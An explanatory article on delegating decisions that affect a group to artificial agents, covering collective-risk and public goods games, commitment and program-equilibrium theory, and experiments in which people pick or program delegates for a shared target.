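# Delegating decisions that affect a group to artificial agents

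## What is handed over: shared stakes, delegates and the games used to study them

Delegating a decision to an artificial agent means letting a program make a choice that a person would otherwise make. People do this when they leave their savings to an automated investment service or let software decide when to charge a car. Often the result affects only the person who delegated, but sometimes it affects a group, because everyone's software draws on the same supply, pays into the same fund or uses the same road. Settings that suit each person individually can then leave everyone worse off. Economists and computer scientists have studied this mostly through small games played for money, and more recently through trials and simulations of AI agents.

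Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, give the example of an apartment building with solar panels and a shared battery. Each tenant has an AI system that must meet the tenant's needs without draining the battery for everyone else. The tenant is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent decides. The AI system is an artificial delegate, a program that makes a principal's decisions in an interaction with others. Suppose that on a winter evening the battery holds less than the tenants would like to use. A delegate can draw power for its tenant's heating right away or leave some charge for later. If it draws power, its tenant gets the whole benefit, while the loss falls on the whole building. If every delegate does this, the battery runs flat early and all the tenants buy expensive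 power from the grid for the rest of the night.

Such situations are social dilemmas, in which each member gains by contributing less or taking more, but all lose if everyone does so. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) sets two conditions: each person gains more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. One of the paper's examples resembles the battery. A household that turns down its thermostat gets cold and saves almost none of the common fuel supply, but if all households keep their thermostats high, the fuel may run out and they all freeze.

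Dawes also distinguished the money a choice brings from what the chooser wants. Few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. A group can therefore face a dilemma in money and still cooperate, because its members care about more than money. A tenant who sets the thermostat in person brings whatever concern they have for the neighbours to the decision, but a delegate acts on that concern only if the tenant's instructions, or the way its makers built and trained it, lead it to do so.

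### Who decides for whom

Three arrangements are easy to confuse. In the building as described, each tenant has a delegate. The tenants could instead leave the battery to a single system that decides for everybody, or some of them could use delegates while others keep deciding for themselves.

Existing shared batteries can look more like the single system. Loveday, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the uptake of solar PV and battery storage*, studied three housing developments in White Gum Valley, Western Australia, with between 3 and 24 dwellings and batteries of 10 to 150 kilowatt-hours. The strata body, which manages the common parts of a building for its owners, runs the panels and battery as common property. Software controls the flow of energy, and a billing system divides the solar power among the residents, who generally had a poor understanding of how the system worked.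 A single system can in principle remove the dilemma because it can account for the loss that one tenant's use imposes on the rest, but it then has to decide who gets what. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) compares households that schedule their own batteries with a central planner that minimises the community's total grid bill, and notes that the planner's schedule may leave some households worse off than if they acted alone.

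When each household has its own delegate, the households don't have to agree on a common objective, but how well one delegate's plan works depends on what the others do. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a collection of simulated power markets for testing learning agents, includes a community of 1,200 households, each with a battery and each treated as a separate agent. A single household profits by charging at noon and discharging in the evening, but when many households do the same, they cancel out the gain. A company selling the same battery software to every flat in a building could run into this problem.

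The mixed arrangement also raises the question of how people behave when some of the other members are machines. In one part of the 2022 experiment, three people played with three agents and did not know which members were which. These people had delegated nothing and could respond to the agents round by round, whereas a principal who has sent a delegate can only watch. So even if people cooperate less, or more, when they play with machines, we cannot infer from this alone what they would instruct a machine to do for them.

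### Games of giving and taking

The experiments on these questions mostly use one of a few standard games. In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common account, which then pays out to everyone. In the linear version, a player with endowment *E* who contributes *c* ends the round with

*E* − *c* + *b* × (everyone's contributions added together),

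where *b* is what each player gets back for every unit in the account. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* uses values that are standard in the literature, an endowment of 20 tokens and a return of 0.3. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner, and the same token contributed is worth only 0.3, so a player who cares about nothing but their own tokens contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Yet in a group of ten, each contributed token produces 3 tokens' worth of benefit in all. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 60 instead of 20. A lone free-rider among nine full contributors does better still, with 74. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* states the general condition in terms of the factor by which the account multiplies contributions before dividing them equally: the players face a dilemma when that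 factor is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players.

A common-pool resource game reverses this. The players start with a shared stock and each decides how much to take, knowing that this leaves less for the others. Dawes calls the two families "give some" and "take some" games. The classic case is Garrett Hardin's pasture, open to every herdsman. In Dawes's numerical version, the pasture supports ten bulls at 1,000 pounds each but eleven at only 900. A herdsman who adds the eleventh bull goes from one animal of 1,000 pounds to two of 900, a gain of 800 pounds, while the total weight on the pasture falls by 100.

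In many versions of the game the stock also grows back, so taking too much today leaves less to take tomorrow. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, turned the battery case into such a game for language-model agents, AI systems built on large language models that take actions as well as producing text. Four agents act as households with spare solar power by day and a need for power by night. Each can store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, cut its own use, or request energy from the reserve. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own supply going and do not mention preserving the reserve. Like a fish population but unlike a real battery, the reserve refills fastest at an intermediate level, so drawing it down too far also slows its recovery. The researchers added this feature to measure when use becomes unsustainable.

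### The collective-risk dilemma

Two of the main experiments on delegation in groups use a different game, the collective-risk dilemma, a public goods game with a threshold in which players contribute to avoid a loss. Each player begins with an endowment *E*. In each of ten rounds, players decide how much to pay into a common account, typically 0, 2 or 4 units, and then see what the others paid. If the account holds at least the target *T* at the end, every player keeps whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short by any amount, then with probability *p*, the risk, all of them lose everything they have left. Nobody gets contributions back in either case, and anything above the target is wasted.

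Write *c* for a player's total contribution. The player then has

*E* − *c* if the group reaches the target,

(1 − *p*)(*E* − *c*) on average if it does not.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues treat the shared battery as an instance of this game. On a natural reading, a tenant contributes by leaving charge in the battery, and the target is the charge the building needs overnight.

Their experiment used groups of six and a 90% risk. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) used groups of four and a 50% risk. The difference in risk changes the payoffs and therefore the kind of game being played.

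| | Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Terrucha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 6 | 4 |
| Endowment *E* | 40 | 40 |
| Target *T* | 120 | 80 |
| Risk *p* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Equal share of the target | 20 | 20 |
| Left after paying an equal share, target reached | 20 | 20 |
| Expected if nobody contributes | 4 | 20 |
| Left to a player who pays nothing while the others reach the target | 40 | 40 |
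| Left to each of the others in that case, if they split the cost | 16 | about 13 |

With six players and a 90% risk, each member keeps 20 if the group shares the cost equally and an expected 4 if nobody contributes. Even if one member pays nothing, the other five do better by covering the gap, which leaves them with 16 each, than by letting the group fail. With four players and a 50% risk, equal sharing and doing nothing both leave each player with 20 on average. Sharing gives 20 for certain, while doing nothing gives an even chance of 40 or zero, so a player who dislikes gambling should still prefer to reach the target. But if the others cover for a free-rider, they end up with less on average than if they let the group fail.

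It helps to look at a player whose contribution decides the outcome. Suppose the others will bring the account to within *x* of the target, and this player, who has paid nothing so far, can either pay *x* or let the group fail. Paying leaves *E* − *x*. Not paying leaves (1 − *p*)*E* on average. Paying is therefore better only if

*E* − *x* > (1 − *p*)*E*, which is the same as *x* < *pE*.

At a 90% risk the limit is 36, nearly the whole endowment. At 50% it is 20, which is an equal share. If only expected money counts, a player breaks even by contributing that share and should refuse to contribute more.

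The game departs from the strict definition of a social dilemma in Dawes, under which a player earns more by defecting no matter what the others do. Here a player earns more by defecting if the others will reach the target anyway or will fall too far short, but gains by contributing if a modest amount would make the difference. The group can therefore fail because members misjudge one another as well as because they free-ride. If everyone expects the others to give nothing, giving nothing is the sensible response, since no single endowment of 40 can reach a target of 80 or 120.

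The case for contributing changes as the game goes on, because money already paid is gone whatever happens. A player who has contributed *c* so far should make a decisive further payment as long as it is below *p*(*E* − *c*). Suppose everyone in the four-player game has paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds. Each has 22 left and the account is 8 short. One more payment of 2 each secures 20 for everyone, while stopping now leaves each player an expected 11, so paying is clearly better, although the choice was evenly balanced at the start. Someone playing in person can notice this in round ten, but a delegate that its principal set up before round one will make the payment only if the principal's instructions happen to produce it.

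Terrucha and colleagues chose the 50% risk deliberately. At 90%, a group that misses the target has almost certainly failed to coordinate, but at 50% its members may instead have decided to take their chances. The researchers had each group play a second time to see which had happened.

The game comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Students received €40 each and played in groups of six, with a group target of €120 that was presented as preventing dangerous climate change. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. At 90% risk, five groups reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. Only one group reached the target at 50%, and none did at 10%.

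The payoffs suggest caution about the common reading of these figures, that cooperation collapses when danger seems remote. At a 10% risk, each member of a group that contributes nothing can expect €36, against €20 in a group that succeeds, so the failures there seem financially sensible. Only at 90% did the groups have a clear financial reason to succeed, so the five failures in that treatment are the ones that need explaining. Ten groups is also a small sample. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the 90% version again with people playing for themselves, eight of twelve groups reached the target, which is compatible with a true rate of a half or of three-quarters.

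The 50% result has held up less well. In the first game of the 2025 experiment, 37 of the 44 groups without delegates succeeded at that risk, whereas Milinski and colleagues had seen one in ten succeed. Terrucha and colleagues point out that their groups were smaller and that they told no story about the climate. Some of their participants could also choose among five contribution levels instead of three. Nobody has tested which of these differences explain the gap. Because success without delegates can range from rare to usual at the same level of risk, measuring what delegation adds requires a comparison with people playing the same game under the same conditions.

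### How a principal instructs a delegate

Principals also differ in the delegation interface they use, meaning the way they tell a delegate what to do. Researchers have tried five main kinds.

The principal can pick a ready-made agent from a menu, as participants in the 2022 experiment did with five agents labelled only by letter. The principal can also set rules for what the agent will do in each circumstance. Terrucha and colleagues had participants fill in a table giving the agent's first contribution, its response to each average contribution by the others, and a total in the common account at which it would switch to a different set of responses. A third method is to supply examples for the agent to imitate. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) had participants choose one of three sets of past reports of die rolls,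 ranging from honest to wholly dishonest. The principal can also set a goal and leave the means open. Köbis and colleagues did this with a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Finally, the principal can write a request in ordinary language, and a language model determines how to act on it.

These interfaces require different things of the principal. A tenant who fills in a rule table for the battery has to decide in advance what the delegate should do when the neighbours are drawing a lot of power. The tenant may well get this wrong, but has to think about the neighbours to do it. A tenant who writes "keep the flat warm and the bill low" has given an instruction that most people would find reasonable, but that doesn't take the neighbours into account.

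## Theory: what changes when players act through delegates

Game theory treats a strategy as a complete plan, with a move for every situation a player could face, so it shouldn't matter whether the player or a perfectly obedient delegate carries it out. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* that the theory has had no formal way to tell the two cases apart.

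The principal writes the delegate's plan before play begins. If other players can see the plan, they may adjust to it, which gives the principal a reason to write a different one. If the plan contains a mistake, the delegate will carry out the mistake throughout the game.

### Instructions as commitments

A commitment device fixes a course of action so that nobody can abandon it later. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice in this way. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer claims they won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe the claim. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has set a limit of $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

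An agent can also help the principal by having different incentives. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

The tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment. Otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility and gained nothing. It can also backfire if both sides use it. If buyer and seller bargain by post, one may sign a binding offer of $16,000 while the other signs a binding demand for $19,000. The sale then fails, although both would have preferred a sale at either price. Tenants who share a battery could have the same problem. A delegate with a visible, unchangeable instruction to draw a lot of power may push the neighbours into using less, but if every tenant sends such a delegate, the battery runs flat.

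### Giving a delegate different aims

Economists took up the idea in the 1980s to explain why a firm's owners might not want their managers to maximise profit. John Vickers published an early model in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied two firms whose owners first choose how to pay their managers. The managers then see each other's contracts and decide how much to produce. The price is *p* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the two firms' total output, so more output from either firm lowers the price for both.

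An owner puts a weight α on profit and 1 − α on sales revenue. With unit cost *c* and output *q*, the manager therefore maximises

α(*p* − *c*)*q* + (1 − α)*pq* = (*p* − α*c*)*q*.

So rewarding revenue has the same effect as understating the cost of production to the manager. In an example with *b* = 1 and *a* − *c* = 12, an owner can either give the true cost or understate it by 3.

| Instructions | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price minus true cost | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
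|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers use the true cost | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Manager 1 uses a cost 3 too low, and manager 2 knows it | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both use a cost 3 too low, and both know it | 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |
| Manager 1 uses a cost 3 too low, and manager 2 doesn't know | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 and 10 |

The first owner cares only about profit, yet earns more by hiring a manager who cares about something else. Manager 1 produces more than profit alone would justify, and the owner gains because manager 2 anticipates this and cuts output from 4 to 3. The second owner has the same incentive. Understating the cost raises an owner's profit from 16 to 18 if the other owner states the true cost, and from 9 to 10 if the other understates it too. The owners thus face a prisoner's dilemma over what to tell their managers. If they can choose any figure, each understates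 the cost by 2.4 and earns 11.52, less than the 16 each would earn if both stated the true cost.

The pasture in the previous section works like this market, since every extra bull lowers the weight of all the others. A herdsman might gain by openly appointing a delegate that undervalues this damage, if the others respond by keeping fewer bulls. When all the herdsmen do this, the pasture ends up in worse condition than if they had managed their own herds.

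The direction of the distortion depends on the game. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with differentiated products choose prices instead of quantities, each owner wants a manager who will charge more, because this encourages the rival to charge more too. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes quantity competition fiercer and price competition more collusive. An owner choosing pricing software would have a similar incentive.

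A visible commitment can also help everyone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 can use it as intended or try to steal from it, and robot 2 can grant free access or control access tightly. In the simplest version, stealing is better for robot 1's owner whatever robot 2 does, so robot 2 tightens control and the owners get payoffs of 1 and 2 respectively. If the first owner visibly programs robot 1 never to steal, robot 2 does best by granting free access, and both owners get 4.

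### When nobody else can see the instructions

When the instruction is secret, manager 2 keeps producing 4, and the first owner ends up with 13.75 instead of 16 (last row of the table). An owner who can't reveal the instruction does best to give the true cost. The rival can work this out, so both firms return to 16. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, partly because contracts last long enough for rivals to learn about them. They also argue that each owner would want the contract known.

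In a University of Chicago study of executive pay, Bloomfield notes Michael Katz's result that revenue-based pay works as a commitment only if firms credibly disclose it. Real firms may not meet that condition. When Bloomfield took up the question, no empirical study had shown that firms used pay this way.

Delegation with visible contracts could in principle achieve far more than it does in the quantity game. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that if everyone knows the contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game played through delegates. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player would want to depart from their plan at any point, even one that play never reaches. The owners in the quantity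 game do badly because they can use only a narrow kind of contract, a weighted sum of their own firm's profit and revenue. Whether principals gain from visible contracts therefore depends on which contracts are available and which they choose.

Secret instructions can still matter when players move in turn, as Katz, and later Fershtman and Kalai in *Unobserved Delegation*, showed with examples. Suppose the seller of the house names a single price to the buyer's delegate. The seller can't see the delegate's instructions but expects it to refuse anything above $16,000, and so asks for $16,000. The delegate accepts, and the buyer has no reason to have let it pay more. But the seller could just as consistently expect the delegate to accept nearly $20,000, and ask for that instead. Secret delegation therefore widens the range of possible outcomes without making the one that favours the buyer any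 more likely.

The theory shows when a delegate could serve as a commitment, but not whether people use delegates that way. The group experiments of Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) and Terrucha and colleagues (2025) provide some relevant evidence.

### Programs that read one another

Schelling's buyer makes an unconditional commitment, but a program can make its action depend on what the other player's program contains. Tennenholtz (2004) built a theory on this possibility in *Program Equilibrium*. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

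In Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 3 if both open it (cooperate) and 2 if neither does (defect). If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single ordinary round, both should defect. Now suppose they act through programs instead.

1. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the text of the other.
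2. One available program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.
3. If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
4. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The player who switched gets 2 at most.

The two programs form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by replacing their own program. The players cooperate without repeated play or an outside enforcer.

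The method extends to groups. Each program contains an agreed action for every player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If the text of one player's program differs from the rest, the other programs limit that player to their threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on someone who responds as well as possible. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as everyone gets at least their threat point. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* contains a similar theorem for conditional commitments in general, with irreversible instructions to an agent as one example.

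In the ten-person public goods game from the previous section, a player can always keep 20 tokens, while full contribution gives everyone 60. Matching programs can therefore sustain full contribution. But if one player submits a different program and contributes nothing, the other nine programs also contribute nothing, and everybody ends with 20.

All this assumes that the programs share a language, always finish running and can read the code that will actually run. Even then, exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. If tenants bought their battery software from different companies, their programs would be very unlikely to match.

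Later researchers designed programs that respond to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. Some cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, and others simulate it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the ε chance of stopping at each step. When one stops, it cooperates, and so does every program up the chain. If ε is 0.1 in the disk-space game, a player who always defects against this program gets 2.2 on average, while a player who uses the same program gets 3.

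Simulation is harder with more than two players. With three, each simulated player has two opponents to simulate and starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, this average is greater than one, and the number of simulations can keep growing.

Players may not cooperate even when they can submit programs that cooperate reliably with one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. If everyone else has submitted a program that always defects, a player gains nothing by submitting a cooperative one.

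### Improving a bargain without predicting it

Tennenholtz's players have to know which outcome they want to write into their programs. People often delegate a difficult negotiation because they don't know what outcome to aim for and expect the delegate to handle it better than they could. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether these principals can still make themselves better off without guessing how their delegates will play.

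In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. If only one country's representative brings an army, that country gets 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both representatives bring armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries can instead agree to tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war, even though a clash without armies would do little harm.

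| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives are to act on, without armies | Countries' actual payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Both refrain | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

To the representatives, the second game has the same structure as the first, so they should make the same choices in it. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless dispute, and every other outcome stays the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the default instructions. The countries can therefore see that they should agree to the change without knowing how much it would raise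 their average payoffs. If the representatives would each have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as they would in the game's symmetric equilibrium, it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other country giving a matching one, because otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed opponent. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs of Tennenholtz's kind can make instructions conditional in this way.

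The assumption about games with the same structure is the easiest to doubt. Schelling showed that labels and context affect how people coordinate, and a representative might well be bolder when a clash carries no danger of war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, but they leave it out of their theory. Their assumption seems more plausible for software that acts only on the payoffs it receives than for a human diplomat or a language model that also considers the context.

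Several safe improvements may also exist, and the principals may disagree about which one to adopt. A principal can avoid a new deadlock by accepting whichever improvement the others propose, but it may then get the less favourable one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead has the programs first work out what they would have done and then "renegotiate" if the result is wasteful.

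### One mistake at the start or many along the way

So far, every principal has given exactly the instructions they intended. The 2024 model of Terrucha and colleagues allows for mistakes. People who play for themselves can make a mistake in any round, while people who delegate can make one only when giving instructions before the game, which the delegate then follows perfectly. Without mistakes the two cases are identical, so any difference in the results comes from when and how the mistakes occur.

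The model uses the six-player collective-risk dilemma from the 2022 experiment, including its 90% risk. Each player intends to follow one of five strategies. Three are to contribute a fixed amount of 0, 2 or 4 in every round. In the other two, a player contributes 2 in the first round and then responds to the other players' average contribution in the previous round. A reciprocating player matches an average of 0, 2 or 4, and a compensating player contributes 4, 2 or 0, respectively.

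Each of the five strategies can be described by four settings: the first contribution and the responses to 0, 2 and 4. Terrucha and colleagues compare three kinds of mistake, each with probability ε. A person playing directly may contribute the wrong amount in any round. A person programming a delegate may get any of the four settings wrong. A person choosing a delegate from a menu may pick the wrong one.

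The strategies then compete in a population of 100. From time to time, one member compares payoffs with another and may copy the other's intended strategy. The probability of copying follows a standard formula,

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))),

with β set at 0.05, so that a lead of 20 units gives a 73% chance. New strategies appear so rarely that nearly everyone uses the same one most of the time. The model gives the long-run share of time σᵢ that the population spends on each strategy *i*. If a group using strategy *i* reaches the target with probability ηᵢ and contributes *C*ᵢ on average, the population's overall figures are

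success rate = Σ σᵢηᵢ and average contribution = Σ σᵢ*C*ᵢ.

In another version, people can also choose whether to delegate, and the delegation rate is the sum of σ over the strategies that involve delegating.

All kinds of mistakes lower the success rate, but at low error probabilities they lower it most when people play for themselves. The table gives the approximate error probability up to which delegation keeps each advantage.

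| Advantage of delegation | Choosing from a menu | Programming four settings |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reach the target more often than without delegation | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Groups contribute more than without delegation | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Most people delegate when they have the choice | 0.38 | 0.09 |

In the middle of these ranges, populations that contribute more do not always reach the target more often. At an error probability of 0.3, for example, populations that choose from a menu succeed more often than populations that play directly, even though they contribute less. An experimenter who measured only average contributions would conclude that delegation was harmful.

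The differences come mainly from the spread of free-riding. Without errors, the population spends about a third of its time on each of the reciprocating, compensating and always-2 strategies, and its groups nearly always succeed. When people play directly, even a small chance of error sharply increases the time spent on always contributing nothing. When people delegate, that strategy spreads more gradually as errors become more likely, and it becomes the most common one at an error probability of about 0.18 with programming and 0.3 with a menu.

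Some of delegation's advantage may come from how the model counts mistakes. At an error probability of 10%, a person choosing from a menu has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. Someone filling in four settings has a 34% chance of at least one error, and someone playing ten rounds has a 65% chance. Many wrong choices from the menu are also harmless. As long as nobody else errs, the reciprocating, compensating and always-2 delegates all contribute 2 in every round, so mixing them up changes nothing. Terrucha and colleagues used the same error probability throughout because no experiment had measured the real ones. If people find a menu of delegates confusing but rarely slip when contributing 2 units by hand, delegation could do worse than direct play.

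The crossing points also depend on the game. In smaller groups, delegation succeeds more often only up to a lower error probability, and with four players it raises contributions only over a very narrow range. In the model, nobody can step in during the game, and the strategies include no way to detect and repair errors.

### The same mistake under two rules

A made-up example shows how much the rest of the instructions can matter after a mistake. Four agents play ten rounds with a target of 80. In the first round, three contribute 2, but the fourth contributes 0 because its principal set the wrong amount by mistake. After that, all four follow the same rule, either reciprocating or compensating. Under the reciprocating rule, an agent contributes 4 if the others' average in the previous round was above 2, 2 if it was exactly 2, and 0 if it was below. The compensating rule swaps the 4 and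 the 0.

| Round | Reciprocating: three agents, each | Reciprocating: fourth agent | Account | Compensating: three agents, each | Compensating: fourth agent | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
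| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 68 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 84 |

Without the mistake, each member of both groups would have contributed 2 in every round, and both groups would have reached exactly 80. A principal who tested the two rules in groups where no one made a mistake would therefore see no difference between them.

With the mistake, the reciprocating agents respond to the missing 2 units by contributing nothing after the second round. The four compensating agents reach the target, but they all try to make up the same shortfall at once, then all stop, then all start again. They succeed partly because they happen to contribute in the tenth round. With nine rounds and a target of 72, they would reach only 68.

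The mistake also costs the principals who did not make it. With an endowment of 40, the three principals who made no error keep 18 each in the compensating group, while the fourth keeps 22. In the reciprocating group, everyone has 38 left but may lose it, so each can expect 19 if the group's risk of loss is 50% and 3.8 if it is 90%. That group was only 2 units behind schedule after round one, so four people playing for themselves could have caught up if one of them had contributed 4 instead of 2 in the next round.

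## Experiments in which people pick or program an agent to help reach a group target

An obedient delegate gets the same result as a principal who carries out the same plan in person. But people may choose a different plan for a delegate than they would follow themselves, and we can't tell from theory whether they do. Two experiments with the collective-risk dilemma tested this, with different results. In the 2022 experiment, groups that delegated reached the target more often than groups whose members played for themselves. In the 2025 experiment, delegating groups contributed at least as much as the others but reached the target no more often, and in one condition much less often.

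### Picking or configuring an agent at a 90% risk

Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran their experiment at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, mostly with students aged 19 to 33. In one condition, 90 people in 15 groups of six each picked one of five ready-made agents and then watched it play. Three agents paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. The other two reacted to the total that the other five group members had paid in the previous round. The compensating agent paid only when that total was 10 or less, and the reciprocating agent only when it was 10 or more, 10 being the total if each of the five pays 2. All five agents stopped paying once the account reached the target.

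Fernández Domingos and colleagues showed participants each agent's full algorithm before they chose one. Thirteen of the 15 groups that used agents (87%) reached the target, compared with eight of the 12 groups (67%) in which people played for themselves.

However, the limited choice of agents could have encouraged cooperation. Four of the five agents contribute something, so even people choosing at random would mostly have picked a contributor. The researchers therefore had another 48 people, in eight groups, configure their own agents. These participants set five parameters: the first contribution, a threshold between 0 and 20, and how much to contribute when the others' total in the previous round was above, equal to or below that threshold. The settings allow more than 800 agents, including ones that never contribute. Seven of the eight groups reached the target.

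About 31% of these participants configured an agent that always pays 2. Another 41% chose a compensating rule, most often one that pays 4 when the others fall below the threshold. Only 10% chose a reciprocating rule, and 8% an agent that never pays. Fernández Domingos and colleagues regard compensating rules as mostly selfish, because a player who follows one is happy to let others pay, and they want future work to encourage reciprocity instead. This may not help, because reciprocating agents can turn one member's shortfall into a collapse, as in the example at the end of the previous section.

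*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports that among the ready-made agents, people most often picked the compensating one and the one that always pays 2. They also picked the always-4 and reciprocating agents more often, and the always-0 agent less often, than a model of direct play had predicted. Domingos and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards behaviour that benefits the group. In a questionnaire, most participants said they had wanted the group to succeed more than they had wanted to maximise their own gain. Both pieces of evidence are fairly weak, because the choices were compared with a model's prediction rather than with how people actually played, and people who have just finished a game about cooperation may prefer to give a public-spirited reason.

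Delegation also came with a wider spread of payoffs. A group using the ready-made agents can reach the target and still leave its members with very different amounts. Suppose one member picks the always-0 agent, another picks always-4 and the remaining four pick always-2. The account grows by 12 a round and reaches exactly 120 in the tenth. The member with the always-0 agent keeps all 40 units, the four with always-2 agents keep 20 each, and the one with the always-4 agent keeps nothing. Someone playing in person in place of the always-4 agent would probably have noticed the free-rider and stopped paying 4 well before the end.

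### What so few groups can support

Each group succeeds or fails as a whole, so the sample size is the number of groups, which is much smaller than the number of participants. The table gives the exact 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

| Condition in the 2022 experiment | Groups | Reached the target | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People playing for themselves | 12 | 8 | 66.7% | 35–90% |
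| Ready-made agents | 15 | 13 | 87% | 60–98% |
| Configured agents | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 47–100% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 | 68.8% | 41–89% |

Across the two delegation conditions, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with eight of 12 without delegation. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the seven failures were distributed at random among the 35 groups, four or more would fall among the 12 groups without delegation about 16% of the time. Including results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely raises this to 20%. Tested separately against people playing for themselves, the ready-made agents give a two-sided *p*-value of 0.36 and the configured agents 0.60. All of these values are well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

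Milinski and colleagues observed ten other groups at the same risk in 2008, and five succeeded. If we add them to the comparison group, people playing for themselves succeed in 13 of 22 groups, and the *p*-value drops to 0.047. But those ten groups played a game about climate change in a different experiment, so a result that depends on including them isn't secure.

The 12 groups in the table come from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not assign people at random to play or delegate. The pandemic also cut short the sessions with configured and mixed groups. An experiment would need about 70 groups, or more than 400 people, in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 67% and 87%. The 2022 result suggests that delegation may help when the risk is high and that a large harmful effect is unlikely, but it doesn't establish the benefit.

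### People and agents in the same group

In the mixed condition, three people played alongside three agents. The researchers took the agents from the successful groups in the configuration condition, hoping these agents would nudge people to cooperate. Eleven of the 16 groups reached the target, about the same proportion as in groups made up only of people.

This was a weak test of the idea because the selected agents differed little from the full set people had configured. Seven of the eight groups that configured their agents had succeeded, so drawing only on successful groups excluded six of the 48 agents. It also kept any free-rider whose group had succeeded.

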